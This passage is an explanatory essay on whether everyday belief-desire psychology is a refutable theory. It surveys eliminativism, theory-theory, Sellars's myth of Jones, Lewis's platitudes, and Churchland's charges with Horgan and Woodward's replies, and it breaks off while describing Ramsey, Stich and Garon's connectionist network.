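# Whether everyday mental-state attribution is a theory that could be refuted

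## Everyday talk of beliefs and desires, and the argument that there are none

People ordinarily explain what someone does by saying what that person believes and wants. *What is folk psychology?* (Stich and Ravenscroft 1994) gives the example that Anna is looking through the peephole because she thinks someone is knocking at the door. This explanation mentions only her belief. Her desire, presumably to see who is there, is so obvious that speakers usually leave it out. Hardly anyone would find the explanation puzzling or ask for evidence that Anna has thoughts and wants. Some philosophers nevertheless hold that such explanations rest on a theory of the mind, that this theory may be badly wrong, and that, if it is, beliefs and desires may not exist.

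Anna's belief and desire explain her action only together. If she thought someone was knocking but did not care who it was, she would have no reason to look. The same is true in the stock example of the umbrella, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). A person who believes it will rain will take an umbrella only if she also believes the umbrella will keep the water off and does not want to get wet. No belief is tied to one particular behaviour, because what someone does depends on everything she believes and wants.

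### Attitudes and their contents

Philosophers, following Bertrand Russell, call beliefs, desires, hopes, fears, doubts and intentions propositional attitudes. A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same one. A propositional attitude is a mental state directed at a proposition, and the standard way to describe it is with a person, an attitude and a "that" clause, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life" or "Yifeng doubts that New York City will exist in four hundred years." Someone else might have a different attitude to the same proposition, such as fearing what Ahmed hopes for. Everyday speech often leaves out the "that" clause, but it is easy to put back. "Henry VIII wanted a male heir" means that he desired that he should have one.

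The content of an attitude is the proposition it is directed at. Everyday explanations of action depend largely on content. Someone who believes that the president dislikes terrorists and someone who believes that terrorists dislike the president are thinking about the same people and the same relation, but they believe different things and may act differently. Content also makes a belief true or false. Anna will go to the peephole even if the noise at her door is only a branch in the wind, because she acts on what she believes to be the case.

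How much must be true of a state before it counts as a belief or a desire? Jerry Fodor, a leading defender of the everyday view, proposed three conditions in his book *Psychosemantics* (1987), which Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, reviewed at length:

- The state has a content that one can assess against the world, as one can ask whether a belief is true.
- The state has causal powers, so that it can help to bring about behaviour.
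- The generalizations that people implicitly rely on when they explain action by belief and desire are largely true of it.

Fodor stipulated these conditions and declined to argue for them, and his reviewers were unsure whether they shared his intuitions. Still, the list gives a fair idea of what human heads would have to lack for there to be no beliefs.

### What "folk psychology" covers

Folk psychology is the usual name for the everyday practice of explaining and predicting people by their beliefs, desires and similar states. Stich and Ravenscroft count five abilities under this heading, and admit that the list is incomplete. People describe one another in these terms, as when someone says that Columbus believed the earth was round. They also explain actions, as with Anna, and predict them. *Propositional Attitudes*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example of prediction.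 If you know that Jay wants to avoid Sally and has just heard she will be at tonight's party, you can work out that he now believes she will be there and will act accordingly. Such predictions very often come true, which is the main reason to think the practice must get something right.

People also anticipate one another's behavior without putting their predictions into words. When a baseball umpire throws out a star player, spectators look at the hot-tempered manager before he moves. Finally, people readily accept generalizations about minds. For example, someone at a bar who wants to order a beer, and has no stronger conflicting desire, will typically order one. The philosopher David Lewis called such generalizations platitudes, meaning that nearly everyone accepts them and knows that nearly everyone else does.

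Writers also use "folk psychology" for whatever underlies the practice. Some mean a mechanism in the head that produces the attributions, and others mean a set of claims about minds that people accept.

### The argument in four claims

Philosophers who doubt that beliefs exist are called eliminativists, and their view is called eliminativism or eliminative materialism. Some eliminativists also doubt the existence of pain or conscious experience, but the argument discussed here concerns propositional attitudes. It relies on the notion of a theoretical posit, a thing that people suppose to exist because its existence would explain what they observe. Nobody had seen a molecule when physicists first posited them, but supposing that gases consisted of molecules would explain how gases behave. Eliminativists hold that beliefs are posits too, and that when we see Anna walk to the door, we posit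 a belief to explain it.

Stich and Ravenscroft found that eliminativists were not always careful about what they were asserting, and separated four claims:

1. "Belief", "desire" and similar words are terms of a common-sense theory of the mind, the theory known as folk psychology.
2. That theory is seriously mistaken. Much of what it implies about the causes of behaviour is false.
3. A mature science of the mind and brain will not refer to beliefs, desires and the rest.
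4. Beliefs, desires and the rest do not exist.

The second claim, that the theory is seriously wrong, assumes that there is a theory. If understanding other people were instead a skill, like riding a bicycle, people could do it well or badly, but it could not be false, and the claim would not apply.

The order of the argument after this point is unclear, as Stich and Ravenscroft remark. Sometimes both sides seem to assume that the falsity of the theory is enough to show that there are no beliefs. The claim about science then follows, because a mature science should not mention things that do not exist. At other times they seem to take the theory's falsity to support only the prediction that science will do without beliefs, and then to infer from that prediction that there are none. Stich and Ravenscroft had trouble finding anyone who explicitly argued for this last step.

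Neither route is secure as it stands. People can be very wrong about a thing that exists, and science leaves out plenty of real things. Jones and colleagues point out that the world contains comfortable chairs and Picasso prints, though no respectable science has a place for either. They suggest Fodor would probably answer that beliefs differ from chairs because beliefs matter only as explanations of behaviour. If science finds no such causes, the explanations are false, and it hardly matters whether people still call something a "belief". The forecast about mature science is also weak because that science does not yet exist.

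The best-known statement of the position is Churchland's (1981) *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*. He expected a completed neuroscience to displace both the principles of folk psychology and the things it refers to. He argued that folk psychology leaves much of mental life unexplained, has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and does not fit with the rest of science. He thought these objections made elimination a possibility to take seriously, but did not prove the case for it.

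### How the objects of a theory come to be dropped

People have discovered before that something they used to explain behaviour did not exist, so the idea of discovering that there are no beliefs may be less absurd than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives the example of demons. A fourteenth-century observer who saw a man convulse and shout might have posited a demon that had taken possession of him. Physicians now explain such behaviour by conditions such as schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome. Nothing in their accounts is close enough to a malevolent spirit with supernatural powers for a doctor to say that this is what demons turned out to be. So people concluded that demons had never existed, although the convulsions were real.

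Not every change of theory leads people to conclude that the thing described never existed. Physicists changed their account of light beyond recognition and went on believing in light. Which way a change goes depends at least partly on how far the old description is from anything in the new account. Eliminativists expect us to conclude that there are no beliefs, as we concluded that there are no demons. They accept that Anna walks to the door and that something in her brain causes her to, but they deny that anything in her has the features that common sense gives to a belief, above all the combination of having a content and causing behaviour. This also separates them from philosophers who hold that a belief is a state of the brain, since those philosophers keep beliefs and say what they are made of.

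### What would be lost

Fodor wrote that the collapse of common-sense psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species". He thought that only common-sense physics is as central to human thinking. But he was not predicting a collapse. His book aimed to calm the panic about one, and he saw no decisive reason to doubt that a great many everyday explanations are literally true.

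Stich and Ravenscroft give examples of what would follow if there were no beliefs or desires. Historians ask whether Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation because he wanted to abolish slavery or because he thought it would weaken the Confederacy. If no one wants or thinks anything, both answers are false. Philosophers since Descartes have asked which beliefs are justified, and the answer would be that none are, because there are no beliefs. A therapist could not help a patient by removing an irrational belief.

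Eliminating beliefs and desires would damage values too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) reports a common view that folk psychology underwrites moral, legal, educational and clinical practices. To respect a patient's wishes, a doctor must find out what the patient wants. A liar tries to make someone believe something false. Courts ask what the accused intended. If nobody wants, believes or intends anything, it is unclear what these practices track, or whether anything could replace them. Churchland, who was less worried about this than Fodor, held that people would still care about how they ought to think, though they would have to rebuild that concern in the terms of a better theory.

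### Three accounts of how people understand minds

Most of the debate, as Stich and Ravenscroft observed, has been about whether folk psychology is false. Many of its defenders grant that it is a theory. *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay* (Horgan and Woodward, 1985) describes it as a sort of common-sense theory and argues that it is a good one. Yet people do not feel that they are applying a theory when they explain Anna's behaviour, still less when they report their own beliefs. Whether everyday mental-state attribution is a theory that could be refuted is a question about the first of the four claims. There are three main accounts of what people do when they understand one another.

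According to theory-theory, people understand minds by using a theory, usually an unconscious one, of how mental states cause behaviour. On this view, Anna's neighbour explains her trip to the door by applying general principles about belief, desire and action to it, much as an engineer applies the laws of mechanics to a bridge.

According to simulation theory, people understand others by applying their own thinking and decision-making to imagined inputs, without needing a theory of minds. The neighbour imagines hearing a knock and wanting to know who is there, decides what he would do, and expects Anna to do the same.

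The narrative practice hypothesis is Daniel Hutto's view that children learn to explain action by reasons through guided exposure to stories about people who act for reasons. On this view, the neighbour's competence gets its structure from the stories he grew up with and the adults who helped him follow them, and he need not have rules about minds stored in his head.

Only theory-theory seems to give the eliminativist something to refute, so several philosophers have concluded that the argument against beliefs would fail if either of the other accounts were right. That conclusion is disputable, because an eliminativist may need much less than a theory, perhaps only the assumption that people have a concept of belief and that nothing in the world fits it.

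## Theory-theory: everyday psychology as a set of laws or models

Anna's neighbour would probably be surprised to hear that he used a theory to work out why she went to the door, but Churchland thought such surprise was weak evidence that he hadn't. People once took it as plain fact that all things fall in one preferred direction through space, and that a moving object soon stops if nothing pushes it. Both beliefs were false theories. Churchland suspected that people recognise a common-sense belief as a theory only when it is ancient and obviously wrong.

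His own case starts from how well people predict one another. Predicting and explaining behaviour requires at least rough generalizations that connect it with the circumstances. Anna's thought that someone has knocked explains her walk to the door only if having such a thought is generally connected with going to look. The same generalizations support claims about what she would have done if she had heard nothing. Theory-theorists conclude that people share a body of such generalizations, and that beliefs and desires are the unobserved causes it describes.

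The view also offers a simple answer to the question of how anyone can know that other people have minds. Nobody can deduce Anna's thoughts from her movements, and generalizing from one's own case relies on a sample of one. According to Churchland, the claim that she has thoughts is a hypothesis, credible to the extent that it predicts her behavior better than rival hypotheses do. A Martian with a very different psychology could reach the same hypothesis by watching her.

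### Sellars's story of Jones

Self-knowledge looks like a counterexample to theory-theory, because people do not usually study their own behaviour to find out that they are thinking about lunch. Wilfrid Sellars dealt with this problem in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) with a story about imaginary ancestors.

The ancestors' language describes only public objects and their observable properties. Sellars called it Rylean, after Gilbert Ryle, who had explained much talk of minds as talk about behaviour. The ancestors can say what a person's words mean and whether they are true, but they have no word for a thought. They see that people often reason aloud and then act intelligently, but that people also do so in silence. To explain this, a genius named Jones proposes that speech is the last stage of a process that begins inside the speaker with something like speech, and that this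 process can occur even when no words come out. If a hungry man says "Here is an edible object" and eats it, the true cause of his eating, given his hunger, is the inner version of that sentence. Jones calls these inner episodes thoughts.

Jones models thoughts on utterances, so thoughts, like utterances, have meanings and are about things. But they don't involve a hidden tongue moving or an inner sound. Thoughts might turn out to be events in the brain, though Jones has no opinion about that.

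Jones then teaches the theory to everyone else. At first they apply it to themselves as they apply it to others, by observing behaviour. Later Jones trains a man named Dick to report his own thoughts directly. Jones applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that p" and his behaviour supports it, and frowns when it does not. In time Dick gives fairly reliable reports without observing his own behaviour.

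Dick's reports are fallible even though they feel immediate to him. His training made him only fairly reliable, so he will sometimes report a thought when the state that Jones posited is absent. Stich and Ravenscroft add that Jones's whole theory might be wrong, a more drastic possibility that Sellars did not stress. Dick learned to report his thoughts by matching what he said to what Jones inferred from the theory, so if the theory is wrong, all of his reports could be false, however sincere he is.

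Jones is fictional, but the argument does not depend on his having existed. Tripodi's *Revisiting the Myth of Jones* shows this by restating the argument as a conditional claim that people with certain conceptual resources would acquire the concept of a thought if they learned a certain theory and received a certain training. If such people would talk about their minds just as we do, they would report their beliefs as easily and confidently as we report ours, so our ease and confidence cannot show that we are infallible.

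Theory-theorists sometimes draw a stronger conclusion than this from the story. Sellars wrote that it would be "most misleading" to call concepts of thinking theoretical concepts, though he thought the contrast between theory and observation helped clarify them. The story undermines the idea that each of us simply sees that he has beliefs, which is an obstacle to eliminativism, but it gives no reason to think that Jones was wrong.

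### Churchland's laws

Churchland thought one could reconstruct the laws of everyday psychology from the explanations people give. Three of his examples follow, in words and then in symbols. Here x stands for any person, p and q for any propositions, ∀ means "for every", and the arrow means "if ... then".

- Someone who hopes for something, and discovers that it is so, is pleased.
  ∀x ∀p [(x hopes that p & x discovers that p) → x is pleased that p]
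- Someone who believes one thing, and believes that if it is true then another is, believes the other, barring confusion, distraction and so on.
  ∀x ∀p ∀q [(x believes that p & x believes that (if p then q)) → x believes that q]
- Someone who wants something, believes that a certain action would bring it about, and is able to do it, does it, barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies.
  ∀x ∀p ∀q [(x desires that p & x believes that (if q then p) & x can bring it about that q) → x brings it about that q]

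The last of these applies to Anna, who wants to know who is there, believes she will know if she looks through the peephole, and is able to look. Unless she has a stronger desire or a better plan, she will look.

Churchland compared these laws with laws about physical quantities. The phrase "has a mass of n kilograms" describes something once a number replaces n, and "believes that p" describes someone once a proposition replaces p. Physical laws then make use of the relations between numbers:

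∀x ∀m ∀f [(the mass of x is m & the net force on x is f) → the acceleration of x is f/m]

Psychological laws use relations between propositions in the way that physical laws use relations between numbers. A two-kilogram ball under a force of ten newtons accelerates at five metres per second per second, since ten divided by two is five. Similarly, someone who believes that Henry's pet is a scorpion, and that if it is a scorpion it is poisonous, comes to believe that it is poisonous, which is entailed by the first two propositions.

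Churchland held that being directed at a proposition is a structural feature of the concepts people use to describe minds, and no more mysterious than the use of numbers to state masses. Many philosophers had thought that such directedness sets the mind apart from everything physical.

The comparison shows that everyday psychology can take the form of a theory, but not that anyone uses these laws to make predictions. An engineer can write down laws that describe how a cyclist stays upright, even if the cyclist knows none of them. So the comparison supports the external reading of folk psychology, on which it is a set of claims about minds that people accept, more than the internal reading, on which it is a mechanism in the head.

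The qualification "confusion, distraction and so on" makes the psychological laws harder to refute than the comparison with physics suggests, because it covers whatever turns out to have got in the way. Churchland pointed out that the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, also has an exception, for very high pressure or density. But a physicist can measure the pressure and say in advance whether the law will hold.

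### Lewis's platitudes

If mental words belong to a theory, we should be able to say how the theory gives them their meaning. Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, explained this with a story in which a detective tells his listeners that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. He describes each of them, saying for example that X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda and that Y set a time bomb in the attic. His listeners have never heard the three names before, and he never defines them, but everyone understands them by the end. They understand that X is whoever did the things that X does in the story, so if Plum did them, Plum is X.

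Lewis proposed treating everyday psychology as a theory that defines the mental states it mentions. The theory consists of platitudes about how mental states, sensory stimuli and behaviour cause one another, along with others such as "toothache is a kind of pain". Pain is then whatever state has the causes and effects that the platitudes attribute to it, and the same goes for belief and desire. Lewis, who also stated the method formally, required only that most of the platitudes be true, so a few false ones would not undermine the definitions.

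He agreed that the story of Jones was a myth, but suggested that it was a good one if mental words mean what they would have meant had it been true. He admitted that he had not tested this, but offered as evidence that the platitudes linking mental states to behaviour seem almost true by definition, and that many philosophers had found it plausible to define mental states by behaviour. Both facts make sense if mental words get their meaning from those platitudes. The proposal also explains why people hardly ever cite a psychological law when they explain an action. Saying that Anna has a certain belief already implies that she is in a state with the regular connections to behaviour that the platitudes describe.

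The weak point of Lewis's account is its list of platitudes. What people commonly believe about minds is an empirical question, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy there is no evidence that Lewis did the research needed to answer it. His philosophy may have influenced what seemed obvious to him. Most people, for example, may think of pain mainly as a feeling and regard its causes and effects as incidental. This worry is less serious for beliefs, which have no obvious feeling of their own. By 1994 Lewis had concluded that finding the principles of folk psychology takes more than gathering platitudes, because people know those principles only tacitly, as they know the grammar of their language.

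### From platitudes to a theory in the head

One objection to the story of Jones is that no parent teaches a child a theory of mind, and few people could state one. The comparison with grammar answers this objection. English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and linguists explain this by supposing that speakers store the rule unconsciously. Stich and Ravenscroft point out that cognitive scientists explain many abilities in this way.

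They doubt that the brain stores the platitudes themselves. Anyone who accepts the generalization about scorpions would accept countless others like it, and it would be absurd to suppose that the brain stores each one separately. There are also probably too few platitudes to account for everything people can do. More likely, a smaller set of abstract principles lies behind them, and some of these might use concepts that the person who holds them would not recognise.

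Theory-theorists disagree about how people come to have such a theory and what form it takes. What it would mean to refute it depends on which of them is right.

### The child as scientist

The developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman hold that children build their theory of mind by the methods scientists use. Drawing on the history of science, Gopnik described how scientists first dismiss observations that conflict with their theory as noise, then patch the theory if such observations persist. Next they try a new theory on the cases the old one has most trouble explaining, and finally they apply it everywhere. She argued that children go through the same stages, and that most of them add the idea that a belief can be false at about age four. Researchers usually interpret children's success at the false-belief task as evidence that they have acquired this idea.

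On this account, refutation is an ordinary event. A small child who expects people to look for things where the things really are will keep seeing people look in the wrong place, and will eventually change her theory. Every adult has therefore already given up at least one theory of mind. But these changes give the child a richer conception of belief rather than leading her to conclude that there are no beliefs. She could in principle reach that conclusion by following the evidence, but the evidence eliminativists hope for would come from neuroscience, not from the everyday behavior she observes in her family.

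Critics have attacked the comparison's claims about both science and children. In geology, two rival programmes, vulcanism and neptunism, seem to have merged, so Gopnik's pattern may not hold throughout science. If children theorize separately, they should reach different theories at different ages, but most seem to reach the same one at about the same age. Some psychologists dispute this uniformity and report considerable variation between cultures.

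### The inherited module

Other theory-theorists take the shared timetable as evidence that the theory is largely innate. Many of them place it in a module, a mental mechanism that deals with a single subject and makes little or no use of what the person knows about other subjects. On this view, experience may trigger and tune the module, but the basic concepts are innate. These theorists also argue that five-year-olds know more about minds than they could have learned from their surroundings.

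That argument is hard to judge without knowing how much five-year-olds need to know. Hutto suspects that philosophers overestimate it. John could predict that Betty will stop at a red light by reasoning about her belief that stopping is safest and her desire to be safe, or just by knowing that most drivers stop at red lights. Children may also learn more from their surroundings than nativists allow, since parents arrange much of what their children encounter, including the stories they hear.

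The principles of an innate module for understanding minds could be false even if its owner were unable to revise them. Churchland compared people's certainty that they have beliefs with the ancient certainty that the heavens turn daily. Astronomers refuted the ancient view, but the sky still looks as if it turns. Scientists might likewise show that the module's principles are false while everyone, including the scientists, went on seeing people as believers. The module's evolutionary history would not guarantee its truth either, because natural selection could favour a mechanism that predicted behaviour well enough whether or not it described the causes correctly.

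A module need not be innate. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks the module for understanding minds is a product of culture, like the ability to read. If she is right, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis's platitudes may not be common to the whole species. An argument that refuted one society's theory of mind might then not refute another's.

### The model

Philosophers usually understand a theory as a set of claims, but scientists often work with models, imaginary systems that they study because a real system may resemble them. Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, gives the example of the one-locus model of natural selection, a family of simplified populations that biologists build from a few standard ingredients such as genotypes and fitness values. He suggests that people understand one another in a similar way, using a stock of elements, including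 beliefs, hopes, fears and moods, and a general idea of how these interact. To make sense of someone, they assemble an imaginary profile and work out what a person with that profile would do.

Heidi Maibom had proposed a similar view in 2003, partly to explain why people who are good at predicting others cannot state any useful laws. If people's knowledge consists of a model, she argued, it may be of an ordinary kind and need not be tacit. She allied her view with a tradition that describes the fit between model and world in strict formal terms. Godfrey-Smith preferred a loose notion of resemblance because it lets people use one model for many purposes.

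His main distinction is between a model and a construal of it, meaning a view about how the model resembles its target. Someone who wonders whether the driver ahead wants to turn left needs only a correct prediction, and hardly cares about that driver's actual mental state. A jury that asks whether the accused feared for his life when he fired uses the same model, but construes it as a description of inner causes. People also apply the model to dogs and nations, usually with a weaker construal.

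Strictly speaking, nobody can refute the model itself, only a claim that it resembles its target in some respect. When Godfrey-Smith considers what folk psychology itself is committed to, his answer is "Nothing." If neuroscientists found nothing in the brain corresponding to separate beliefs and desires, drivers could go on using the model as before, but the jury would have trouble doing so.

Godfrey-Smith used this view to dissolve the debate about eliminativism, but part of the debate seems to survive. Although the eliminativist can no longer attack everyday psychology as a whole, they can still attack the strong construals, which people rely on when they assign responsibility. Godfrey-Smith also accepts a drawback of the view, which is that if people often use the model with no definite construal, many everyday statements about what someone believes have no definite conditions under which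 they would be true. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar pointed out to him that one could avoid this result by holding that such statements have a fixed meaning, which speakers put to various uses.

### Are the laws truisms or norms?

Some critics of theory-theory think that evidence could never count against principles like Churchland's. Trying to get what you want may seem to be part of what "want" means, in which case looking for exceptions would be like looking for a married bachelor. Churchland denied that his laws were true by definition, and his law about hope supports him, because people sometimes get exactly what they hoped for and feel nothing.

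Lewis's account suggests a better answer for the platitudes that do seem true by definition. Given how the detective introduced the name, it is trivial that X, if there was such a person, was once Body's partner, but not that there was such a person. In the same way, Lewis held, it is true by definition only that either most of the platitudes about pain are true or there is no pain. An eliminativist can therefore agree that beliefs, by definition, combine with desires to cause action, and still deny that anything in the head fits the definition.

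The objection from rationality is harder to answer. Donald Davidson argued in "Mental Events" (1970) that to find out what someone believes, an interpreter has to assume that she is mostly consistent and reasonable. Suppose she seems to believe that the pet is a scorpion, that all scorpions are poisonous, and that the pet is harmless. The interpreter will suspect that he has misunderstood her before he doubts that people draw obvious conclusions. Other philosophers go further and treat folk psychology as a description of an ideal, so that people who fall short of it are at fault.

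Churchland replied that logical relations between propositions are as much a matter of fact as arithmetical relations between numbers, and nobody calls the gas law a norm just because it involves arithmetic. People value most of the patterns that folk psychology describes, but not all. One of his laws, which nobody holds up as an ideal, is that a person who desires something with all her heart is shattered to learn that it is not so, unless she has unusual strength of character. He added that folk psychology describes people as only modestly rational.

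The comparison with the gas law does not fully answer Davidson's point. Evidence about what someone believes depends on assuming that she is reasonable, while a thermometer reading requires no such assumption about the gas. But physicists protect their central laws too. When a body accelerates for no visible reason, they look for a hidden force before they give up Newton's law. Scientists can explain away any single counterexample in this way, yet they have abandoned well-protected theories as a whole when better ones came along. Davidson's argument protects belief attribution from single counterexamples but not from replacement by a better theory.

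### The defence of alchemy

Churchland also responded to functionalists, who hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role, whatever it is made of. Some of them concluded that no discovery about the brain could displace folk psychology, because it describes an abstract organization that many different materials could share. Churchland allowed that Fodor, at least, left it to psychologists to discover which functional description of people was right. He still rejected the defence, answering it with a parody.

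Alchemists attributed the properties of substances to four spirits, mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac. They thought the spirit of mercury made metals shiny and able to melt. Chemists had no use for such spirits, and alchemy died out. Churchland imagines a clever alchemist who defends it by saying that "ensouled by mercury" always named a functional state, not a ghostly substance. Anything in that state is disposed to reflect light, to liquefy when heated, and so on. Different materials can be in this state, so the alchemist argues that chemistry, which deals only with what things are made of, cannot refute alchemy. He could even claim to make gold, in a weak sense of "gold".

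This defence would work for a terrible theory as easily as for a good one, so being able to use it is no evidence for folk psychology. The parody does not show that folk psychology is as bad as alchemy, and Churchland needed his other arguments to show that.

If being ensouled by mercury means only being shiny and able to melt, many things are ensouled by mercury, but the alchemists were still wrong about almost everything else. Philosophers could similarly protect the claim that beliefs exist by requiring so little of a belief that something in the head is bound to qualify. Lewis's functionalism requires more. He let common-sense platitudes determine what a belief must do, and accepted that if nothing comes close to doing it, there are no beliefs.

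### Whether the practice has other purposes

Kathleen Wilkes and Barbara Hannan objected that people use talk of beliefs and desires for much more than explaining and predicting, such as warning, promising and congratulating. Churchland replied in 1993 that theories generally have practical uses, and that these do not stop them from being theories. An electronics engineer uses circuit theory to design radios, and a carpenter uses geometry.

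Van der Burg and Eardley (2000) find this reply unsatisfactory in *Does the Man on the Clapham Omnibus have a Labcoat in his Closet?* They agree that skilled practice sometimes rests on theory, but argue that it does not have to. A jazz musician may improvise well without musical theory, and an immune system gets better at fighting an infection without having learned a theory of disease. They also note that people tolerate many failed predictions about one another, which is not how scientists are supposed to treat a theory. They think folk psychology is more like a collection of technologies. Like a technology, it could disappear if people found something that served them better or if society changed enough, but scientific refutation would not remove it.

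They may well be right about how the practice would end, but whether what people say when they engage in it is true is a separate question. Navigators still calculate a ship's position as if the stars were fixed to a sphere around the earth. The method works even though that picture is false, and the falsity is harmless because no navigator asserts the picture. But a doctor who reports that a patient wanted the treatment stopped is asserting something, and the assertion is false if nobody wants anything.

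## The case that the theory is false, and the replies

If everyday psychology is a theory, its success at predicting what people do is a reason to think it true. Churchland admitted this success but suspected that much of it comes from people picking the cases where the theory works and forcing an interpretation on the rest. He made three charges against the theory, and Horgan and Woodward answered each of them.

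Horgan and Woodward first separated the theory's general principles from the claim that people really have the beliefs and desires we attribute to them. A principle about what people do when they want something does not imply that anyone wants anything, since it would be vacuously true in a world without desires. So Churchland's charges matter only if they count against the claim that people have these states.

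### What the theory leaves unexplained

Churchland's first charge was that folk psychology explains almost nothing about many mental phenomena, including mental illness, creative imagination, differences in intelligence, sleep, visual illusions and the speed with which memory finds what is relevant. For example, an outfielder who runs to the spot where a fly ball will land believes that the ball is in the air and wants to catch it, but that belief and desire do not explain how he gets to the right place.

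Churchland thought the theory did especially badly at explaining learning. People ordinarily think of learning as acquiring and storing beliefs. But a baby must also learn how to form beliefs and reason with them, and she cannot do that by a method that already requires the skill. Fodor answered that thought has a language-like form from birth, so the baby never has to acquire it. Churchland rejected this, and his point about learning therefore depends on a dispute about infants that philosophers had not settled.

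Horgan and Woodward replied that nobody can say in advance which phenomena a theory ought to cover. Critics held optics back by demanding that early optical theories explain facts that belong to the physiology or psychology of vision. Eighteenth-century chemists tried to explain why metals are shiny by the same factors that explained how metals form compounds, and critics faulted Lavoisier for explaining only the compounds. Likewise, a theory designed to explain ordinary actions may not apply to sleep or muscular coordination, which may have quite different explanations.

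This reply seems right, and Churchland partly anticipated it. He conceded that the gaps showed only that the theory was superficial, not that it was false. One can accept this and still hold that Anna went to the door because she thought someone had knocked.

Horgan and Woodward's other reply is weaker. They pointed out that cognitive psychologists explain perception, memory and learning with concepts recognisably like belief and judgment. But nobody can report or reason from the states that psychologists posit to explain, for instance, how people see depth. The more scientists stretch the concept of belief to cover such states, the less their success supports the everyday concept.

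### Twenty-five centuries without progress

The second charge was that folk psychology has not progressed. It even covers less than it used to, since people once explained the weather by the wind's anger and made sacrifices to calm it. Churchland thought we are hardly better at explaining one another than Sophocles was. He called folk psychology a degenerating research programme, a term from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos.

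Horgan and Woodward doubted that folk psychology had stagnated. They suggested that Europeans of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries explained behaviour mostly by enduring character, while people today more often cite the person's situation. They also suggested that people are now more willing to attribute unconscious beliefs and motives. These conjectures are interesting, but the evidence they gave for the first was mainly a contrast between Jane Austen's novels and John Barth's, along with some psychological research suggesting that situational explanations are more accurate.

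They were more convincing when they argued that a lack of progress is not evidence that a theory is false. People have judged for thousands of years that a rock broke a pot or that a camel died for lack of water. Those judgments have not advanced either, yet they are true. Someone who explains Anna's behaviour is like a detective, using general knowledge about causes to settle a particular case rather than trying to discover new laws.

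Churchland could answer that there are no unsolved problems about pots waiting for an explanation. He wrote that a perfect theory would have no need to develop, and that the stagnation of folk psychology was suspicious because the theory left so much unexplained. The charge of stagnation therefore depends on the charge that the theory explains too little. If folk psychology was never meant to explain sleep and depth perception, they were not unsolved problems for it.

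The pot and camel examples are also relevant to a related argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Churchland. According to this argument, folk physics, folk biology and folk epidemiology all turned out to be badly wrong, and the mind is harder to understand than the subjects they covered, so folk psychology is probably wrong too. But common sense was right about what happens to a pot when a rock hits it, even though it was wrong about why moving objects stop. Explanations of particular actions may be more like the judgment about the pot.

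### The fit with neuroscience

Churchland thought folk psychology did worst on his third charge, that it does not fit with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience fit together into a single account of what human beings are and how they move and perceive. Beliefs and desires have no place in this account, and he thought they were unlikely to gain one. He compared folk psychology's position to that of alchemy when chemistry was taking shape.

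Finding beliefs and desires a place in neuroscience would mean reducing folk psychology to it, as physicists reduced the temperature of a gas to the average energy of its molecules. On Churchland's account, an ideal reduction has two parts. Scientists first pair each term of the old theory with an expression in the new one that can replace it wherever it is used. They then show that the main principles of the old theory, translated this way, follow from the new theory.

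Horgan and Woodward agreed that nobody is likely to reduce folk psychology like this, but they denied that it mattered, appealing to a position of Davidson's that Churchland had not mentioned. Davidson held that every particular mental event is a particular brain event, but that no strict laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. Anna's belief that someone knocked would then be something in her brain, and her neighbour's belief in the same thing might be something physically quite different in his. Each would cause what folk psychology leads us to expect, but neuroscientists would have no general formula for translating "believes that someone knocked" into terms describing the brain.

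Horgan and Woodward were right that a theory can be both irreducible and true. Every payment, for example, is a physical event. Coins, cheques and electronic transfers have no interesting physical property in common, but nobody concludes from this that there are no payments.

They were less effective against a weaker version of the charge. A theory gains credibility from its connections with other successful theories, and folk psychology has few such connections. Davidson described a way in which beliefs could exist without a reduction, but this is no evidence that anything in Anna's head functions as a belief. To refute the theory, someone would have to discover what does cause her behaviour and show that it is nothing like a belief. Horgan and Woodward accepted that this was possible and thought it would happen, for example, if psychologists vindicated a radical form of B. F. Skinner's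 behaviourism, which explains behaviour by a history of rewards and punishments, without appeal to inner states.

### Beliefs as separable causes

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, described a more specific discovery that they thought would refute the theory. They began with a feature of everyday belief that they called propositional modularity. People ordinarily treat a belief as having content and causal powers, and also as a separate item that someone can gain or lose, and that can be active or idle, independently of their other beliefs.

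Suppose that Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. This would be odd, but everyone understands it. Or suppose that Alice went to her office wanting both to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and that either desire would have been enough. People assume that there is still a fact about which of them moved her. Perhaps she went only to see her assistant, although she would have gone to send e-mail if the assistant had been away.

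The same holds for reasoning. Inspector Clouseau hears that the butler spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. He knows that the hotel is closed for the season and the train no longer runs. If he concludes that the butler is lying, he may have relied on what he knows about the hotel, the train, or both.

Most psychological models of memory had this feature. In one common type, each remembered proposition is a node in a diagram, linked to the concepts it involves. A modeller can erase the node for "cats have paws" without changing anything else, and can check whether a particular memory search passed through that node.

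### A network with no separable parts

Ramsey and colleagues then built a small artificial neural network that stored propositions differently. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. They gave each proposition a code of sixteen digits, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate. "Dogs" was 11000011 and "have fur" was 00001111. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by the strength, or weight, of its connection to that input, and adds up the results along with a fixed number called a bias:

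activation of hidden unit j = f(b<sub>j</sub> + w<sub>1j</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2j</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + ... + w<sub>16j</sub>x<sub>16</sub>)

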